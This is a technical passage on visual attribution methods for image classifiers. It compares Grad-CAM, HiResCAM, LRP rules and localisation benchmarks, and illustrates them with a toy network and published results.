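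The score can be any output with a gradient, not only the score for an image class. Selvaraju and colleagues also used class activation maps to explain image captions and answers to questions about pictures. When they asked a network for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

### Why Grad-CAM averages the gradient

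The averaging comes from an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, where it does no harm. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed CAM for networks that end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, followed by a single linear layer. Leaving out the bias, the score of such a network is

S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_p f_k(p) = (1/Z) Σ_p Σ_k w_k f_k(p)

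The second form only swaps the order of the sums. The inner sum is the class activation map, M(p) = Σ_k w_k f_k(p), and the score is its mean. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, so their score is the map's total. The decomposition is exact because the network itself weights every position equally.

Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor. Raising one cell by 1 raises its channel's mean by 1/Z, which raises the class score by w_k/Z. The derivative is therefore w_k/Z at every position, and so is the average derivative, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel's weight. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM divided by Z, and the rescaling in step 6 removes this difference.

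For example, if we replace the toy network's output layer with average pooling and weights of 4 for A and 2 for B, the means are 2 and 1, so the score is 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10. CAM gives (20, 0, 0, 20), whose mean is 10, and Grad-CAM gives (5, 0, 0, 5). Both maps correctly divide the attribution equally, because the last pair now contributes half of the score.

Grad-CAM also works on networks without this ending. To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace its dense layers and retrain it, which raised its classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the unmodified VGG-16 and drew a box around the largest bright region of each map. With one guess per image, the class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 57.2% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better, at 45.1% compared with 46.4% for Grad-CAM.

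### Why people use the last convolutional layer

Selvaraju and colleagues favoured the last convolutional layer because it combines high-level content with position. Another reason to use a deep layer is that each channel gets a single weight, which only makes sense if what the channel responds to bears on the class in the same way wherever it appears. A deep channel might respond to dogs' heads, which comes close to meeting this condition. An early channel might respond to vertical edges, which could belong to the dog in one place and to a fence in another, so no single weight would suit both.

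The gradient is also more reliable near the output. It gives a linear approximation of the layers above the chosen one, which is exact when only one linear layer remains and less accurate with each additional nonlinear layer.

The grid of the last convolutional layer limits the map's detail, so a finer map from that layer requires changing the network. Zhou and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet, whose final grid has only 7 by 7 cells. They removed its last convolutional layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, added one new layer and retrained. The localisation error with five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the classification error with a single guess rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. They attribute the original network's worse localisation to its coarse grid, which is plausible, but the new layer and the retraining could also have contributed to the improvement.

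A coarse grid is often detailed enough to reveal a fault in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine pictures for each. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, keeping the classes the same size, and a retrained network reached 90%. This improvement is better evidence that the first network relied on gender than the maps alone, since a map can highlight a face that the network didn't use.

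### What the later steps discard

The ReLU in step 5 removes every cell whose weighted sum is negative. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only the evidence for a class, and negative cells tended to belong to other objects in the picture. In their test, leaving out the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%. The negative cells are still useful for seeing what counted against the class. We can recover them by negating the gradient, which changes the sign of every weighted sum, so the ReLU keeps exactly the cells it dropped before. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it marks should make the network more confident in the class.

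Negating the gradient can't recover evidence that cancelled within a cell. Suppose the toy network's nonzero output weights for B were −1.5. The channel weights would be 0.5 and −0.75, and the first cell would get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A cell where strong evidence against the class cancels most of the strong evidence for it looks as faint as a cell with little evidence either way.

The rescaling in step 6 hides how strong the evidence was overall. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a picture of a cat and a dog, after which VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" about 6 in 10¹⁷. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair for location, but it also means that a bright, well-placed map doesn't show that the network gave the class a high probability.

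Upsampling blurs the boundaries between cells. With linear interpolation, the toy map (2.5, 0, 0, 2.5) becomes (2.5, 1.9, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.6, 1.9, 2.5). The second input gets three quarters as much as the first, although gradient times input gave it one ninth as much. The third input gets 0.6, although its cell had a value of 0. The upsampled values add up to 10, twice the score, so sums over a region should use the original cells instead.

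### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds over the channels:

M(p) = Σ_k f_k(p) · ∂S_c/∂f_k(p)

This is gradient times input with the cells as the inputs. For the toy network it gives (5, 0, 0, 0), the same cell map found earlier by multiplying each cell's value by its output weight. It correctly leaves out the last pair.

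Draelos and Carin explain the difference by noting that each channel in Grad-CAM adds a scaled copy of its feature map to the final map, with all of its signs kept or all of them reversed. The gradient may indicate that the same activation raises the class score in one corner and lowers it in another, but Grad-CAM loses this distinction because it applies a single weight to the whole channel.

HiResCAM's guarantee holds at the last convolutional layer of any network with exactly one fully connected layer after it. The score is then S_c = Σ_k Σ_p w_k(p) f_k(p) + b, with a separate weight for every cell of every channel. The derivative of the score with respect to f_k(p) is w_k(p), so each cell of the HiResCAM map equals that cell's contribution to the score, and the map sums to the score minus the bias b. The guarantee does not hold for networks with several fully connected layers or for maps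 made at earlier layers. It also applies only to the cells, not to the pixels in their receptive fields.

Under global average pooling, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last layer, because the derivatives that Grad-CAM averages are already the same at every position. This is true even if several dense layers follow the pooling. The choice between the methods at the last layer therefore matters only for networks that weight positions separately, as VGG does. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks that pool, and they had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling to compare the methods on them.

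This probably explains why *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found the two kinds of map strikingly similar on a classifier called MobileNetV2. The standard MobileNetV2 ends in global average pooling, which would make the two maps identical on a grid of any size. The paper attributes the similarity to the small 7 by 7 grid, but the toy network's grid has only four cells and its two maps differ completely.

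Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each map and the locations their modified networks used, for 20 object classes in the PASCAL VOC photographs. HiResCAM's distance was always zero by definition, because for these networks its map is the record of what each location contributed. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. The workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin warn against counting this in Grad-CAM's favour, because a classifier may have used the tracks to recognise a train, and a faithful map would then have to mark the tracks. In chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network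 had based two lung findings on the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

Averaging the derivatives can still be useful. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) treats the cells as players in a game whose payoff is the score. A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over every order in which the players could join. If we approximate the score by its gradient, a cell adds the same amount in every order, its activations times their derivatives, so its Shapley value is its HiResCAM value. But Cai points out that derivatives in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image. Averaging the derivatives preserves more of that layout, though it may not divide the score exactly among the cells.

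This defence seems sound for earlier layers and for networks with several nonlinear layers above the cells. It fails where HiResCAM's guarantee applies, because the derivatives there are the weights of the last layer. Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, keeps the game and improves the approximation by adding second derivatives.

### A network with a wall in it

We built the toy network to ignore half of its input. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) restricted a realistic image classifier in the same way and also proved a result about a simple untrained one.

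Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All other weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value of the cell in row i and column j satisfies

E[M(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

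Here the feature maps have h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixels in the patch under the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it doesn't depend on whether the cell lies in the half that the network uses.

In the proof, each channel's weight α_k is proportional to a sum of the linear layer's random weights, so it is normally distributed with mean zero. For fixed filters, the weighted sum at a cell is also normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation σ grows with the activations there. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves an average of σ/√(2π). The number 20 comes only from the inequality used to turn this average into a formula, and the exact average is positive for any number of filters.

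So in any one random network, an active cell is as likely to be blank as bright. The theorem means that Grad-CAM treats the two halves alike, not that it always highlights the unused half.

To find out whether the problem persists after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16. They removed its last pooling layer, which leaves a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently set to zero the first dense layer's weights for the lower nine rows of cells. Only the upper five rows can affect the output. The share of the image that can't affect the output is much smaller than nine rows out of fourteen, because the cells' receptive fields extend into the area below the fifth row. That row's centre is 72 pixels from the top and its receptive field extends another 98, to row 170, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no effect. After training on ImageNet, the network had the correct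 class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of validation images, against 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the loss is small because the objects in ImageNet pictures are usually centred.

They then made two sets of 100 images. Each set had one image for each of 100 animal classes, with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen band. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet picture to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them to fit.

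Several methods differ in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM++ averages only the positive gradients and uses higher-order derivatives to set how much each position counts. Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, masks the image with each upsampled feature map and weights that channel by the model's score for the masked image. Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and weights that channel by the relative drop in the score. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients, giving more weight to positions where the feature map is more active. Eigen-CAM takes its weights from the feature maps' principal component, without regard to the class. Opti-CAM searches for the weights whose map works best as a mask on the image.

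The table shows each map's magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared values) inside the unseen band, as a percentage of the whole map's magnitude. A uniform map would score 49%.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
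| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Every method except HiResCAM gives each channel a single weight and marks the unseen band. Better weights can't prevent this, as the toy network shows. Its first and last cells hold the same activations, 4 in A and 2 in B, so any single weight per channel gives both cells the same value. For example, Ablation-CAM's weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and its map is (3.6, 0, 0, 3.6).

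Because the measure works with squares, a value of 22.7% for Grad-CAM means that about 5% of the map's summed squares fall in the band, so most of the map lies over pixels visible to the network. However, the measure counts only the band. The wall also cuts off cells over visible pixels higher up, and the measure doesn't penalise attribution on those cells even though they have no effect on the output.

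HiResCAM's formula gives zero below the wall because the derivatives there are zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that this has a drawback. The HiResCAM map is blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image. But the upper cells' receptive fields reach down to row 170, so animals in between can affect the score without getting any colour. HiResCAM therefore avoids Grad-CAM's error of marking pixels that can't affect the score, but it may leave out pixels that the network used.

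Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only an untrained network with a single linear layer. They defend the lack of training by citing work in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and the single layer by noting that a single final layer has been the norm since ResNet. The second defence is weakened by the fact that ResNet pools over positions before its final layer. A network that does this can't have a wall of this kind, and Grad-CAM at its last layer agrees with HiResCAM. They hope to extend the theory to ResNet-like networks and to test more images.

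### Later comparisons and variants

HiResCAM's advantage doesn't always hold for networks outside its guarantee. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) applied HiResCAM and LayerCAM, a related method that keeps only the positive derivatives, to a detector that finds harbour seals in aerial photographs. The brightest point fell inside 125 of 132 labelled boxes with LayerCAM, but only 92 with HiResCAM. The peaks outside the boxes are more likely errors in the maps than signs that the detector relied on the background, because masking parts of the image in or near the boxes suppressed 97% of detections. The errors may occur because a seal in an aerial photograph is small and upsampling can shift a peak off it.

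Sharper maps aren't necessarily more faithful either. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 pictures of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When the network saw only the marked region, its confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. This comparison favours the broader map because a larger region leaves more of the picture intact. But Grad-CAM also did better when the researchers deleted or restored pixels in order of importance, a test in which the size of the region matters less.

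Newer variants mostly try to improve the weights or combine several maps. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages maps over noisy copies of the input, which can suppress fine detail, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026). Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid noisy gradients, but they need a forward pass for every channel, and Cai estimates that they typically take hundreds of times as much computation as gradient-based methods. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) merges a gradient-based map with one made by masking, on the assumption that regions where the two agree are probably reliable. The walled network is a counterexample, because Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both mark the band that it can't use.

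## How much of the difference comes from the layer

The usual side-by-side comparison of relevance maps and class activation maps changes both the method and the number of layers explained. People often describe relevance maps as fine but noisy and class activation maps as coarse but well placed, but the noise could come from either the method or the number of layers. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) proposed separating the two by applying every method at the same layers, and did so for two networks. Their 2023 extension covered seven networks and added LRP.

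### Four photographs in a grid

To measure localisation, one has to know where the evidence is. An object's outline is a poor guide, because a classifier may also use the surroundings. Rao and colleagues therefore join four photographs of different classes into a two by two grid, 448 pixels on each side. They explain the score for one of the four classes and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on the photograph of that class. If A⁺(p) is the attribution at pixel p, with negative values set to zero, the localisation for photograph i is

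L_i = Σ_{p in photograph i} A⁺(p) / Σ_{all p} A⁺(p)

A perfect map has a localisation of 1, and a uniform map has 0.25.

The grids contain only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, so each photograph contains strong evidence for its own class and presumably little for the others. Every method produces four maps for each of the 500 grids, or 2,000 in total. The networks are VGG11, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. The main comparison applies each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and upsamples the smaller maps to the size of the grid.

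Evidence for a class can come from outside its own quarter of the grid. If two of the photographs show dogs of different breeds, features of one dog can raise the score for the other's breed. A map that marks both dogs then gets a lower localisation score, even if it correctly shows what the network used. When Rao and colleagues looked at the worst-localised maps, they found many that marked features the network may have used.

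### Every method at the same depth

At the input, the positive attributions from gradient times input and integrated gradients are almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Both methods improve steadily at deeper layers, and at the last layer they localise about as well as Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM localises poorly except near the last layer. At the input of VGG19, its median localisation is below the 0.25 of a uniform map. This is unsurprising given its formula. The input's "feature maps" are its red, green and blue channels, so Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by one weight and adds the results. Two pixels of the same colour then get the same value wherever they are, and the map is little more than a tinted copy of the grid.

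So the good placement of class activation maps depends heavily on the layer where people compute them. But part of the agreement between methods at the last layer follows from their definitions. Gradient times input, summed over a layer's channels, is HiResCAM, which equals Grad-CAM at the last layer when global average pooling follows. Five of the seven networks end in this pooling and a single linear layer. The gradient is then constant, so integrated gradients from a zero baseline also give the same map. On these five networks, the three methods could differ only through small effects of upsampling.

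The methods also agree on the two VGG networks, which are a real test because they have several dense layers after the convolutions. On VGG19, the localisations of integrated gradients, gradient times input, Grad-CAM and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time) correlate strongly across grids at the last layer. This supports the claim that depth explains much of the usual contrast between the methods, although not all seven networks are real tests of it.

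### A grid with the connections cut

A second test, which Rao and colleagues call DiFull, makes it certain where the evidence is. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately, and the score for a class depends only on the feature maps of its own photograph. Any attribution to the other three is therefore an error. The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class, to catch methods that mark whatever looks like the class. The VGG with a wall uses the same idea, but in DiFull no receptive field crosses the boundary.

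The toy network is a small version of this test, since its last pair of inputs repeats the first pair without affecting the score. Gradient times input places all its attribution on the left half, so its localisation is 1. Grad-CAM's cell map, (2.5, 0, 0, 2.5), has a localisation of 0.5, no better than a uniform map.

The photographs gave the same result. Gradient times input and integrated gradients localised almost perfectly at every layer, with small losses from upsampling. At the last layer, Grad-CAM and the other methods that give each channel a single weight marked both photographs of the repeated class. LayerCAM avoided this error because it doesn't average over positions. Grad-CAM failed here even on the networks with global average pooling, because positions no longer count equally once the connections are cut. The difference between the methods remains when they all work on the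 last layer, so depth can't explain it.

The gradient-based methods' perfect result is weaker evidence of their quality than it seems, because the gradient is zero over the disconnected photographs and so is anything multiplied by it. A method that filled the connected photograph with random positive numbers would also pass. Rao and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as necessary for a good method, but not sufficient. They found similar results in a version that allows the receptive fields to overlap neighbouring photographs.

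### Why one form of LRP does well at every depth

LRP seems to be an exception to this pattern. Rao and colleagues used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.25 in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions and the bounded-input rule on the pixels. This combination localised well at the input, the middle layer and the last layer, so it appears to offer both fine detail and good placement.

To find out why, they replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and varied γ on VGG19 and ResNet152. They tried 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, as well as the limit of very large γ, which is equivalent to z-plus. Localisation was poor up to 0.01, particularly at the input, and high at every layer from 0.1 upwards. Changing γ alone can therefore make the same method, with the same layers, produce either a map that looks like a noisy gradient map or a well-placed one. A common choice is 0.25, which is well within the range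 where localisation was high.

They explain this by how relevance changes sign between layers. At γ = 0, a neuron with positive relevance can pass negative relevance to some of its inputs, and the next layer can reverse the sign again. A rule that counts only positive contributions passes on no negative relevance, so positive relevance at the last layer stays positive through the lower layers. The epsilon rule in the dense layers already gives the last layer good localisation, and the rules in the layers below preserve it.

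The toy network shows that good localisation depends little on the lower layers. Its cell map is (5, 0, 0, 0). The z-plus rule divides the 5 units as (4, 1), the flat rule divides them as (2.5, 2.5), and an absurd rule could divide them as (1, 4). All three have a localisation of 1, because every unit stays under the first cell. In a grid, relevance can leak into a neighbouring photograph where receptive fields overlap, but otherwise the last layer determines where relevance falls in the input map. Good localisation with this form of LRP is therefore evidence about the dense layers, but little evidence that the detail inside the photograph is right.

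Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derive how strongly γ limits the mixing of signs. When relevance passes down through one layer, the sum of its absolute values can grow at most by the factor

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

Here c is the ratio of negative to positive contributions in the neuron where that ratio is highest. The first B cell of the toy network has contributions of 3 and −1, so c is 1/3. At γ = 0 the factor is 2, matching the split of one unit into 1.5 and −0.5, and at γ = 0.25 it is 1.73. γ matters much more when contributions nearly cancel. With c = 0.9, the factor is 19 at γ = 0, 17.4 at γ = 0.01 and 6.1 at γ = 0.25. The bounds for successive layers multiply, so a small improvement per layer becomes a large one over sixteen layers. The bound fits the measurements, in which γ = 0.01 was too small to help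 much, but it describes the worst neuron and doesn't predict the exact value at which localisation recovers.

A larger γ can also make the maps for different classes too similar. Maeß and colleagues point out that spreading relevance evenly over the whole input would be perfectly stable but uninformative. For each input, they put the maps for all classes into a matrix and examine its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. If only the first is nonzero, every class has the same map up to scale, which is the collapse that Sixt and colleagues proved for z-plus. Maeß and colleagues therefore argue for a moderate γ, large enough to suppress noise but small enough to keep the maps for different classes distinct.

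The grid test doesn't show this drawback, since scores were no worse even in the z-plus limit. Its four classes occupy separate quarters, so relevance only has to fall in the right quarter. Sixt and colleagues' test, with two classes on one photograph, is much harder for a rule without negative shares.

LRP's success on the disconnected grid also depends on how the network is wired. Suppose we add two neurons to the toy network, each of which sums the last cells of A and B to get 6, and connect them to the output with weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, so the score is still 5. If the output layer uses z-plus, its positive contributions are now 4, 1 and 6, and the last pair of inputs receives 6/11 of the relevance, about 2.7 units. Rao and colleagues built a similar pair of cancelling neurons into VGG19, and nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs.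 Z-plus can therefore mark inputs that have no effect, although nobody would design a classifier this way by accident.

### Turning a fine map into a coarse one

Mixed signs also make gradient-based maps look less well localised than they are. Suppose the correct half of a small input has attributions of (6, −4, 5, −3) and the wrong half has (5, −6, 4, −5). The positive values add up to 11 and 9, so the localisation is 11/20 = 0.55. Averaging each adjacent pair gives (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), which raises the localisation to 1. The original values already contained the information about location, but the measure leaves out the negative values that would have cancelled the misplaced positive ones.

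Rao and colleagues blurred real maps with a Gaussian kernel of width K and standard deviation K/4. On VGG19, localisation improved as the kernel grew, and at K = 257, integrated gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blurred map still explains the entire network but has lost its fine detail. Even at K = 129, Rao and colleagues found such maps somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's.

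They also measured how similar the two methods become with blurring. The table gives the rank correlation, across grids, between the localisation of Grad-CAM at the last layer and that of a blurred map at the input.

| Kernel width K | None | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
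| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.78 means that the two methods tend to do well and badly on the same grids. Their maps may still differ pixel by pixel, although the published examples for VGG19 look alike. The agreement is much weaker on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues say the blurring needs no choice of parameters, but the kernel width is a parameter, and the results in the table depend on it.

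They explain the improvement using the effective receptive field. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input sums to the score, so its sum over a small region approximates that region's contribution. If each cell depends mainly on a limited area, summing over an area of that size nearly recovers the cell's contribution. The sizes are at least compatible, since a cell in VGG19's last convolutional layer has a theoretical field of 252 pixels by the formula of Araujo and colleagues. This is close to the width of the widest kernel, and the Gaussian gives most of its weight to the middle of that area.

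Blurring does not systematically improve gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation. This held for ResNet18, ResNet152 and a version of VGG19 with normalisation layers added, which suggests that these layers are responsible rather than the ResNet design as a whole. For example, an activation of 3 that reaches the next layer with a weight of 1 contributes 3. If normalisation first subtracts a mean of 4, the next layer receives −1, and a bias has to add back the missing 4. Gradient times input then assigns the activation a contribution of −1. The positive part belongs to the bias, which has no position in the image, so averaging over neighbouring pixels cannot recover it.

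Blurring still improves integrated gradients on these networks. One likely reason is that none of their total goes to biases, so their sums over regions remain meaningful. They are therefore the safer choice for networks with normalisation when blurring the map or adding up its values.

One can also make LRP coarser on purpose by choosing a cut-off layer, as Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) do in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*. LRP divides relevance by the usual rule above that layer and by the flat rule below it, which splits relevance equally across each receptive field. Repeating the equal split over several layers involves the same path counting that produced the pattern (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), so each cell's relevance spreads out in roughly a bell curve. The result should resemble a blurred map of the cut-off layer. The cut-off has to be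 among the convolutional layers, because an equal split in a dense layer would spread relevance over the entire image.

Bach and colleagues tried this on CaffeNet, retrained for the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC. They interpreted the coarse maps as showing which part of the picture the network concentrated on, and the fine maps as showing the local cues within that part. The network had also learned to use chandeliers as evidence for "chair", since the two tend to appear in the same living rooms. Bach and colleagues suggest that a pathologist could use a coarse map to find suspicious tissue in a large image and a fine map to check it. They give only example pictures, without measurements, which show that the resolution can be adjusted but not which setting is more faithful.

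### What a well-placed map can still get wrong

Both grid tests treat each photograph as a single block. If a network recognises a dog by its ears, a map that marks only the paws gets the same localisation score as one that marks the ears. This is a serious gap for fine maps, which are made to show detail within a region.

Checking the detail requires inputs whose role is known in advance, so *AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic networks. It compares positive attributions with the features that should count in favour, and negative attributions with those that should count against. Even in these controlled cases, maps from different methods disagreed. Another option is to delete parts of a real image, which can change how the methods rank. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), integrated gradients could surpass class activation methods on such a test.

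### Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. These networks cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a token, and mix the tokens through attention, which forms weighted averages whose weights depend on the input. "The last layer" is less clearly defined in them. Many vision transformers classify from one extra token, the class token. The final patch tokens then have no effect on the score and their gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in the network. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that some adaptations weight the tokens' features and others weight the attention maps, which also requires choosing among attention heads. "Grad-CAM" results from two transformer papers may therefore come from quite different computations.

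Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks from the transformer family, using 1,000 images. One common localisation measure is how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside the object's bounding box. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on this measure for three of the networks. *HiLRP* (2026) also reports 1.00 for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, but its other Grad-CAM values match those of Nishankar and colleagues too closely to count as an independent check. The measure is very easy to satisfy because the boxes are large and usually central, and a randomly chosen pixel falls inside the box 61% of the time.

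Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured what share of each map falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map would get 0.18. The table includes VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Gradient times input | VarGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
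| PVT-v2 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

VarGrad, a method that works at the input, equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, so good placement doesn't seem unique to class activation maps. But the researchers ran each method at its usual layer, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer's depth. They also took the absolute value of every attribution before measuring it. This counts evidence against a class the same as evidence for it, which puts signed maps such as gradient times input at a disadvantage.

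Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT even though that network's final grid has 7 by 7 cells, the same as Swin's. Nishankar and colleagues blame its linear attention (a form of attention that needs less computation), which makes every cell depend on the whole image. This can't be the full reason, since ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also mix information across the whole image and Grad-CAM does well on both. Nishankar and colleagues also found that activity in EfficientViT's final feature maps was spread more evenly over the image than in Swin's. This seems closer to the cause, because a weighted sum of nearly flat feature maps contains little information about location.

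In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ran a grid test on four vision transformers. Gradient times input scored 30% to 33% and integrated gradients 32% to 40%, against 25% by chance on a two by two grid. Two forms of LRP designed for transformers scored 37% to 58%. These results look much like the input-level results on convolutional networks, but the percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, because Wróbel and colleagues describe their measure as whether the brightest location falls in the right region. Their own method, DAVE, scored 51% to 66%. It treats the attention weights as constants and averages the maps of slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. The comparison doesn't include Grad-CAM or test the methods at several depths, so the evidence that the methods converge at the last layer still comes from convolutional networks.

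The propagation rule matters on transformers even when depth stays fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adapts the alpha-beta rule to ViT-B/16 and, like DAVE, holds the attention weights constant. Using the ordinary gradient through the attention blocks instead reduced localisation from 0.711 to 0.624.

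## Combining fine detail with class localisation

Selvaraju and colleagues say that a good visual explanation should be class-discriminative and high-resolution. Grad-CAM is class-discriminative but coarse, while guided backpropagation is detailed but gives nearly the same map for every class. Several methods try to combine both properties in one map. Most start from a coarse map and add detail, and a few start from a fine map and sum its values over regions of the image. Either way, the sharp edges in the image make it easy to produce a sharper map, so these methods need evidence that the added detail reflects what the network used.

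### Multiplying a coarse map by a fine one

Selvaraju and colleagues' own answer, Guided Grad-CAM, is a multiplication. It upsamples the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map:

R_i = G_i · M(i)

Here G_i is the guided backpropagation value at pixel i and M(i) is the upsampled Grad-CAM value there. The only extra computation beyond Grad-CAM is a backward pass to the input.

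For the toy network, we can upsample the Grad-CAM map by copying each cell's value to its two inputs. Grad-CAM then gives 2.5 to each input in the first and last pairs, guided backpropagation gives (1.5, 0.5, 0, …), and their product is (3.75, 1.25, 0, …). The product sums to the score of 5 only by coincidence. If we double all the output weights, the score doubles to 10, but both maps double too, so their product sums to 20.

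The multiplication corrects Grad-CAM's worst error on this network, because no gradient reaches the last pair of inputs and so they get zero attribution. But multiplication can only remove attribution, so anything that either map misses is also missing from the product. The 3 to 1 ratio between the first two inputs comes entirely from guided backpropagation, whereas gradient times input gave a ratio of 9 to 1.

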